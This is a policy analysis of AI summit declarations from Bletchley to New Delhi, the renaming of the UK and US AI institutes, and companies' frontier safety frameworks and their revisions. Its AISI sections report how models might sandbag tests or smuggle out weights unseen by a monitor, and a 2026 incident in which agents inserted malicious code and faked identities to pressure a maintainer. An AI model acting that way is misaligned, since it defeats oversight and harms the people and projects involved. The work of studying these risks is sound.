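The declaration leaves out other frontier AI work at the summit that governments could easily have mentioned. Brookings reports that Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and that civil society groups discussed how to test models whose abilities exceed what existing benchmarks can measure. The word "frontier" still appears in the title of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of company pledges.

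### A text settled before the delegates arrived

From the EU's side, the drafting was quick. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), a notice in the Austrian parliament's database, shows that the European Commission announced its plan to join talks on a declaration only in mid-January. By 10 February, national delegations had a revised draft, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later, a Council note presented the same wording for the Commission to endorse on the EU's behalf.

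The final declaration differs only trivially from the draft of 10 February. The Indian editors corrected two English errors ("in complimentarily with" and "will work to fostering"), changed "centered" to "centred" and added a comma. They also removed a blank space for the number of countries and replaced a placeholder list (A, B and C) with the names of the endorsers.

Nobody removed frontier risk from the declaration during the summit, and neither the speeches nor the 300,000 visitors changed what governments agreed. However, the draft had already been revised, and an earlier version may have said more about safety. If any government argued for such a passage, it had failed to secure it before 10 February.

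### Who endorsed it, and how many

India released the declaration a day late, on Saturday 21 February. The text was ready, but the list of signatories was still incomplete. On Friday the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said more than 70 had signed and he hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). He declined to give details of the contents.

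Published totals vary because countries kept joining and journalists sometimes counted organisations as countries. On 21 February, Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported these as "88 countries" in its headline. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the official total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The extra name may have been there from the start, since an earlier list in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) appears to contain 89 names without the three latecomers, one more than Vaishnaw had announced.

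By any count, the New Delhi text received the widest endorsement of any summit text so far. Twelve African states endorsed it, up from seven in Paris, though Nigeria and South Africa, which had both signed in Paris, did not. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey endorsed the New Delhi text. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. Getting them to support the same text was an achievement for Indian diplomacy, but it also suggests that the endorsers had to concede little.

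### Why the United States endorsed it after refusing in Paris

The United States was a surprising name on the list of endorsers. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office and led the American delegation, had told the delegates on the Friday, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). After his speech, the American news site Common Dreams reported that the United States would apparently not be among the endorsers, but the country was among them a day later.

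Little else in the speech suggested that the United States would sign. Kratsios argued that focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic, because too many international forums still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". Calling the risks speculative goes further than leaving them out of a text because, in the terms scholars use for disputes over norms, it rejects the core claim and not only how that claim is applied.

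Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, attributed the endorsement to the interests of industry, which she thought had approved the agenda. Before the summit, in an essay introducing its work on the event, her institute had described each summit as a tussle between the host's ambitions and the AI industry, in which the original vision of safety had become steadily more diluted.

The wording supports part of her case. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments had assigned the developers of frontier models a particular responsibility for safety, and in Paris they had at least noted the companies' commitments. The New Delhi text refers to industry only in connection with companies' own voluntary measures. Yet the Paris signatories had also asked almost nothing of companies, and the United States had still refused to sign. An undemanding text may therefore have been necessary to get an American signature,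 but it was evidently not sufficient.

Brookings took the endorsement as a possible sign that Washington accepts voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal structures of global governance. Since the Paris statement was voluntary too, the opposition to formal governance must explain most of the change in Washington's position, and the two texts do differ on that point. In Paris, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. Kratsios singled out that same dialogue as an example of a forum ruled by fear. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the UN or use the word "governance". It also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", to which the Americans had reportedly objected in Paris. Its endorsers instead promise twice to respect national sovereignty or national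 laws.

Brookings's argument is weaker where it cites Kratsios's remark that regulatory frameworks are necessary for public trust. He was talking about American law, so the remark is not evidence of his view of international agreements. A few minutes later he told governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining "purely symbolic" efforts. That phrase fits the declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

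Trade may help explain why a US delegation so hostile to symbolic agreements joined this one. Kratsios had come to promote the American AI Exports Program, which helps other countries build their own AI systems on American chips, cloud services and models. He announced new financing for developing countries and a technology corps within the Peace Corps, and he reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed an export rule that put India in "a supposed second tier". The same day, the two countries signed a bilateral declaration favouring an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". This is an inference from the timing, but with exports to promote, the United States had little reason to snub its host over a text that required nothing of it.

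All three explanations can be true. Kak's is about who benefits, Brookings's is about what kind of cooperation Washington will tolerate, and the trade explanation is about why it would sign rather than stay silent. The wording hardly changed after 10 February, so the Americans cannot have won their concessions at the summit. Either the drafters had already left out what Washington disliked, or Washington decided late that the existing text was harmless.

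Britain's signature is also puzzling, though commentators have mostly ignored it. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, officially because it was too weak on global governance and national security. Yet it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has less on governance and nothing on national security, unless the passage on secure AI counts. This weakens the official explanation and makes it somewhat more likely that Britain was aligning itself with the United States both times.

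### The texts of the four summits side by side

The table below compares the main texts that governments agreed at each summit. Seoul has two columns because its leaders and ministers adopted separate documents. The word counts are based on the published texts, excluding titles and lists of signatories, and include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based".

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
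|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries and 2 organisations | 90 countries and 2 organisations |
| "Frontier" | 8 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| "Catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Risk" | 18 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control", twice | Absent | Evading human oversight | Absent | Absent |
| Dangers named | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | None in particular | Chemical and biological weapons, deception, autonomous replication | Harm to information integrity | None |
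| Thresholds | None | None | A plan to identify them | None | None |
| Follow-up with a date | A meeting in 2024 | The next summit, in France | Proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | Several events in 2025 | None |

The sharpest change comes between Seoul and Paris, where uses of the word "frontier" fall from 13 to zero. But the leaders' declaration shows that heads of government had nearly stopped discussing the subject a year earlier. New Delhi completed a change that was already well advanced by removing the last named danger, the last mention of earlier summits and the last dated event.

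Counts like these are useful mainly because they are easy to check, but they can mislead in several ways. The clearest example is Seoul, where the same ten countries and the EU adopted both a leaders' text and a ministers' text on consecutive days. The word "frontier" occurs twice in the leaders' text and 13 times in the ministers' text. Someone who read only the leaders' text would have concluded that governments had largely lost interest, while their ministers were writing the most detailed description of frontier risk that any summit has produced. The Australian Government has published both documents on one page.

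Word counts also don't show how a word is used. One of the leaders' two uses of "frontier" at Seoul is in the title of the company commitments. The ministers there described loss of control carefully without using the phrase, so a search for it would find nothing. "Catastrophic" occurs only once in the Bletchley Declaration, but in what was arguably its most important sentence.

There is only weak evidence that a host must choose between many endorsers and a clear statement of danger, although the top row of the table suggests such a trade-off. The ministers' statement at Seoul was the most specific text, and it attracted almost as many countries as the Bletchley Declaration. No host has yet asked ninety governments to endorse a paragraph on biological weapons or loss of control, so nobody knows how many would refuse. No later summit text revokes the Bletchley Declaration, even if it omits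 those dangers, and New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the first summit.

A summit can also have results that its declaration doesn't mention. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, points out that the earlier summits were designed to produce practical results, not binding standards. Its example from Bletchley is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention.

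## What the renaming of the British and American institutes changed

By the New Delhi summit, neither of the institutes that Britain and the United States had founded around the time of the Bletchley summit still had "safety" in its name. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and an international network of such bodies dropped the word in December. The names are weaker evidence of what became of the Bletchley agenda than what the staff test, who they work with, and whether companies still show them unreleased models.

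### What Peter Kyle announced in Munich

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study such crimes with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

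The government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, who had led the original taskforce and now chaired the institute, said its focus had been on security from the start.

The press release did not mention loss of control, one of Britain's two priorities at Bletchley. Meyer wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Fortune, 2025) that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for AI "running amok". That was a reasonable conclusion to draw from the press release alone.

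Kyle removed that impression ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Commons science committee. The letter repeated most of the announcement but ended with a paragraph on future dangers (Kyle, 2025). He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that Britain must not ignore them. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Loss of control was therefore still in the remit, although the press release had not mentioned it.

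Kyle also justified the change in the letter by saying that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In 2023 its access to models had depended on promises from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff can download open models without the developers' permission, so testing them did not depend on companies' goodwill.

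### Safety, security and six research domains

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean keeping a system from hurting people, including by accident, and "security" to mean protecting people and systems from someone who wants to harm them. A car with faulty brakes has a safety problem, and one that a thief can start without the key has a security problem.

Some AI risks are easy to classify as either security or safety. A gang that uses a model to write malicious software is a security problem. A model that marks down job applicants from one ethnic group causes harm without any attacker, so it belongs to safety in the broad sense that Kamala Harris argued for in 2023. Loss of control is harder to place, because the danger comes from the system itself. But researchers can treat the model as the possible attacker and test whether their defences would hold. Staff at the AI Security Institute do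 much of their work on this basis. Its list of research areas includes how people can oversee AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned".

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is the best single record of the institute's priorities after the renaming. It sets out six domains of risk.

| Domain | What the staff study | Does the danger need a human wrongdoer? |
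|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Help with attacks on critical infrastructure and with profitable cybercrime | Yes |
| Dual-use science | Misuse of systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks | Yes |
| Criminal misuse | How much models add to what a criminal could already find online | Yes |
| Autonomous systems | Whether models can get round human control, and whether they tend to try | No |
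| Societal resilience | Overreliance on AI, disruption to jobs, unstable markets, AI failures in vital services | No |
| Human influence | Persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots | Not always |

Half of these domains fit poorly under a strict meaning of "security". Societal resilience was a new activity for 2025, so the institute took on more social questions after its name change. Meyer's report that it was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" turned out to be wrong.

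Kyle told Parliament that the institute's new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But Meyer pointed out that the institute had earlier examined whether AI might reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services, and had invited grant applications on such topics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute might now go unaddressed. Kyle answered that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through a fund for technical remedies and work on responsible adoption. Neither seems to replace a team that can examine a frontier model before its release.

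### What AISI did under its new name

Kyle's assurance holds up best on loss of control. According to its research agenda, the autonomous systems team borrows methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a disaster and work backwards through everything that would have to go wrong first. The team then splits a dangerous capability into smaller skills and builds a test for each, often with simulated websites and networks.

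This produced a benchmark of 50 tasks for autonomous replication. In one task, a model must smuggle out a set of model weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing. Ministers at Seoul had named replication and the evasion of oversight as severe risks in May 2024, when most of them had no way to test for either. A year later, a British team was running tests for both. The team also planned to measure models' propensity to escape control as well as their ability to do so, a distinction the ministers had also drawn.

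The team was particularly worried about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could. A model that did this could hide any other dangerous skill, which would make every result the institute produced less reliable. According to the agenda, a model could sandbag by misbehaving so rarely that a limited number of trials would miss it, by waiting for evidence that the date for testing had passed, or by recognising a test and underperforming.

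In *Our 2025 year in review*, which covers the first year under the new name, AISI's director wrote that the institute had by then tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (Beaumont, 2025). Its staff had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to attack the safeguards that stop models from helping with biological weapons, and had found dozens of weaknesses. They had also published in the journal *Science* a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. A new partnership with Google DeepMind included work on how to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

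Beaumont described all this as a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit". That seems hard to reconcile with Kyle's claim that nothing would change, but the list looks more like an expansion of the remit than a narrowing. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute also published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first overview of its two years of testing, which has one chapter on loss of control and another on societal impacts.

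The UK government also paid outside researchers to work on loss of control. The trade body techUK (2025) reported that a new Challenge Fund supported research on alignment and on ways for people to monitor AI systems and intervene as they become more autonomous. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists another programme, the Alignment Project, among its research investments. Both programmes suggest that the government was still concerned about loss of control.

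On its recruitment page, the AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "priority access to top models". It calls itself the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. It also seems to have kept its funding, although the evidence is indirect. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American body's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. That implies some $80 million a year for the British institute, or roughly £60 million. Spending has therefore risen a little if the £100 million that Emran Mian described in 2023 covered two years, but fallen a good deal if it was an annual figure.

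In the summer of 2026 the institute's staff found AI agents taking unauthorised actions in routine tests, the kind of behaviour they had been preparing for. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and had created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. Eastern Eye, a British weekly, added that models had hidden malicious files and switched languages to improve their chances.

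The institute's staff were testing cyber skills, which every government counts as security, when they found a failure of control. The two subjects were therefore hard to separate in practice, and an institute with a strict security remit would have run into loss of control anyway. The government also let the institute publish the finding, which embarrassed two companies that Britain relies on for access.

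### The turn to defence and the shelter of a new word

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at AI Now, objected to the institute's new partners. She saw the arrangement with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was moving towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She thought the models themselves were a danger there, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary could extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the prospect of AISI investigating this, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could make such systems appear safe before they were ready. She wanted evaluators who were insulated from industry partnerships.

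The government had given her some grounds for that last demand. In the same press release, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services and said it would seek similar deals with other leading companies. A different unit negotiated the agreement, but the agreement meant the government was promoting a company's products while its institute tested them.

There is less evidence that the institute was helping to approve military systems. Kyle's letter describes the joint work with the defence laboratory as assessing what advanced AI can do in areas of science with both peaceful and harmful uses. That is a study of threats, and it needs people with security clearance. The links were also not entirely new, since the head of GCHQ had sat on the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. Still, the research agenda gives no detail on dual-use science. It says the institute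 cannot publish its full methods or aims because the work is sensitive, so outsiders who share Khlaaf's concern have no good way to check whether it is justified.

Others might reply that the word "security" protected the institute. No minister has argued this in public, so the case rests mostly on timing. Three days before Kyle spoke in Munich, JD Vance had scorned safety in Paris but supported security. AISI needed models from American companies, and its research agenda lists the US government as one of the main audiences for its findings. It therefore had good reason to describe its work with a word the US government still liked. Meyer's explanation was similar but less kind. He thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump. The word may also have helped at home, because the government had made national security a central part of its general programme.

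AISI kept its access and went on studying loss of control, which is consistent with this account. But nobody can know whether it would have lost either under the old name. If the new name did protect AISI, the research on bias was among the things it gave up in return.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the renaming of the American institute on 3 June 2025. In his statement, quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), he complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he said CAISI would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the following day, called this language "somewhat contradictory"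 and described the change as one of emphasis, from safety to secure innovation.

Much of the American institute's work stayed the same. CAISI would still write guidance, test models and seek voluntary agreements with developers, and it remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In a presentation that month, NIST (2025) called CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties.

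According to Nextgov, CAISI would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its predecessor had no such task. Having to defend American companies abroad will make it harder for CAISI to persuade foreign governments that its tests are neutral.

The dangers Nextgov lists for CAISI are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. In Britain, by contrast, Kyle had put that subject in writing. The renaming may not have been what removed it from the American agenda, however. According to Nextgov, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described a vision in 2024 that centred on reducing the risks of models and on watermarks that separate synthetic content from real. Loss of control is not prominent in that description either.

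On access, the American record improved. The old institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* recalls. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added the three companies in that title. Five of the nine developers that had joined the testing session at Bletchley now had agreements with the US government. The terms appear in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*:

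- CAISI may evaluate models before the public can use them, and go on studying them afterwards.
- Developers frequently hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed.
- Staff from other agencies may take part, and testing may happen in classified settings.

Testing models with their safeguards removed improves on Matt Clifford's 2023 rule of thumb, which was to test whatever version the public would get. It shows what a model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model, whereas testing the public version shows how well the safeguards work at the time of the test.

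By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, which suggests that the safety agenda did not simply end in Washington. But its purpose had changed. NIST says that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. One stated aim is now to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The agreements serve both this aim and public safety, since the same test can reveal a danger to the public and measure a lead over China.

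### How CAISI lost its voice

CAISI lost standing within the government even as its access grew. The Associated Press reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, approved the May agreements and left after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. A June executive order on early access to frontier models put other agencies in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) noted in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

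That same month the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

CAISI was renamed again after an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name now used in NIST's *Super intelligence*. Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials. They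 would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier.

A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but Kratsios, who had dismissed "speculative risks" in New Delhi, would now supervise the staff who measure those risks.

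The halt to publication probably damaged the Bletchley agenda more than either new name did. At Bletchley, governments had agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk. An evaluation that the American government keeps to itself may make the United States safer, but it adds nothing to what other countries know. Other countries would also find this evidence the hardest to gather themselves, because most frontier AI companies are American.

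The British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other and then went in different directions, so the new names cannot explain the difference. The names do reflect the reasons each government gave for keeping its institute. The British government cited protection from serious threats, while the American government cited help for American industry.

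### A network without "safety" in its title

The leaders at Seoul had said they wanted to link the institutes, and in November 2024 the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced its origin to the Seoul Statement of Intent. Its members were government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, together with the European Commission. They described themselves as technical organisations that would advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI, and suggest ways to reduce them.

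The network began with findings from a first joint testing exercise, a common statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, as NIST announced on the day. Joint testing is useful because institutes that examine the same model may get different answers, and they can then look for the cause in their methods before any government relies on the result.

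Thirteen months later, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December 2025, shortly after a meeting in San Diego. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members wanted to redouble their work on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Britain became the network's coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as at the launch, including the United States, so none had left over the change.

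The old title no longer suited a group whose two most prominent members had both dropped the word "safety" from their names. The members' mandates suggest there may also have been a deeper reason, though none of them has given it. CAISI was under orders to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, while the European Commission, a fellow member, had binding rules for powerful models. The two could hardly agree on what governments should forbid, but they could still agree on how to run a test and report its uncertainty.

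"Measurement" is a more neutral word than "safety", which is both its appeal and its weakness. The new title applies equally well to measuring a model's ability to deceive its overseers and measuring its usefulness to an insurance company. The network has since met in Seoul and produced a document on good practice in evaluation. The AI Security Institute's account of the meeting, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, justifies the work by saying that trust in AI and its adoption both depend on understanding why systems behave as they do. The 2024 mission statement gave risk more prominence, although NIST also spoke of AI's "enormous benefits" at the launch.

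The network's membership limits it more than its name does. China, India and Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration but do not belong to the network. China has developers at or near the frontier, so the methods the ten members agree on do not bind the institutions best placed to test some of the most capable models outside the United States.

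## Whether the company commitments and the scientific report lasted

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the International AI Safety Report depended less on what the next host wanted than the summit texts did. Companies made the commitments at Seoul in May 2024, and scientists have kept producing the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. If the frontier agenda moved out of the summits, there should be evidence of it in the commitments and the report.

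### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed at first. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), uses the Bletchley definition of frontier AI and has eight clauses. The first four matter most:

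1. Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples.
3. They will say how they plan to keep risks within those thresholds, including how they will secure the weights of unreleased models.
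4. They will set out what they do when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The other clauses cover investment in safety, internal accountability, public transparency and the role of outsiders. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit.

These promises are conditional. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must have adequate safeguards in place or stop. A company can make such a promise years before having to act on it, and outsiders can later check whether the company kept it.

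But each company chose its own thresholds. Home governments were to have a say only "as appropriate", and the governments' own plan to propose shared thresholds produced none. A company could therefore satisfy every clause by setting its thresholds very high. The signatories also allowed their approaches to "evolve", as long as they publicly gave their reasons. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

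### Who published a framework

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked whether the 16 companies had met the deadline. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the group found that six had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part and six had fallen short. In a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, the group named Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that had not fully met the commitments. xAI's framework was still a draft on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit.

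Four more companies had joined by then, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). There were twelve frameworks by March 2025 and still twelve in December, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them. METR is an American organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its list includes ten of the original 16 signatories and omits IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Wildeford's question after the Paris summit about Mistral's framework was still unanswered.

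None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In December 2024, however, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate domestic safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to test models before public release and throughout their life cycle. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, including loss of control.

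*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-led World Internet Conference, also recommended setting capability thresholds in advance and testing before deployment for dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax contributed to the report. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped lead it, wrote in 2025 that the Paris hosts had removed discussion of risk.

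Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, but the timing of the others suggests that the deadline mattered. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, and METR had counted twelve by March, so most must have appeared within a few weeks of the Paris summit. Some of those companies might have written a framework without the deadline, but they probably would not all have done so in the same quarter.

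### What the frameworks contain

The published frameworks vary a good deal. METR found that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, although the Seoul text allows companies to define thresholds by other measures, such as estimates of risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

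The researchers, from an organisation called SaferAI, found three general weaknesses:

- Most companies had almost no process for finding dangers they had not already listed.
- All scored below 25 per cent on saying how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure it.
- For loss of control, companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards.

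Several companies also judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry if each developer points to the others.

These marks need careful reading because SaferAI's researchers used a scheme that one of them had helped design, and they graded what companies wrote down, not what staff do. A company with good practices and a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also accept that a young field will look poor beside industries with decades of experience. Their more damaging finding is that phrases such as "may consider" often leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word.

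There is some evidence that the frameworks have changed companies' conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Other companies also added safeguards to new models that year after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. These safeguards take effort, though Anthropic later described their cost as reasonable. Holding back a profitable model because of a framework would be a much larger sacrifice.

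### How companies revised their promises

Companies can rewrite their frameworks, so a commitment may not last from one version to the next. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by the seven companies that had published at least two versions. Three out of four material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In nearly two thirds of cases, readers could not identify the change and its direction from the company's own account of the revision, and weakenings were harder to spot than improvements.

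Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to "substantially accelerating from ...". The new wording has no number for an outsider to check, yet the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI did not explain any of its four revisions, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly.

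Zhu's headline figure leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added, more than 50 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. With these included, a little under half of all the changes weakened commitments. The count also gives a minor procedure the same weight as a promise to stop development. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, with help from versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. Other Claude models produced similar results on a sample, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate.

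Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, made the most important revision. On 24 February 2026, three days after India released the New Delhi Declaration, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. The old policy had implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new version dropped this commitment, which Williams and Freund called particularly concerning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

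Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished after stronger models had arrived.
- Politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway with the US federal government.
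- A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers.

Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while others went ahead, less careful developers would take the lead. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds a public roadmap of non-binding goals, along with risk reports every three to six months.

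Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They noted that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors did not adopt similar safeguards, and they thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to retain a promise it would not honour. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and they feared that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more open in return.

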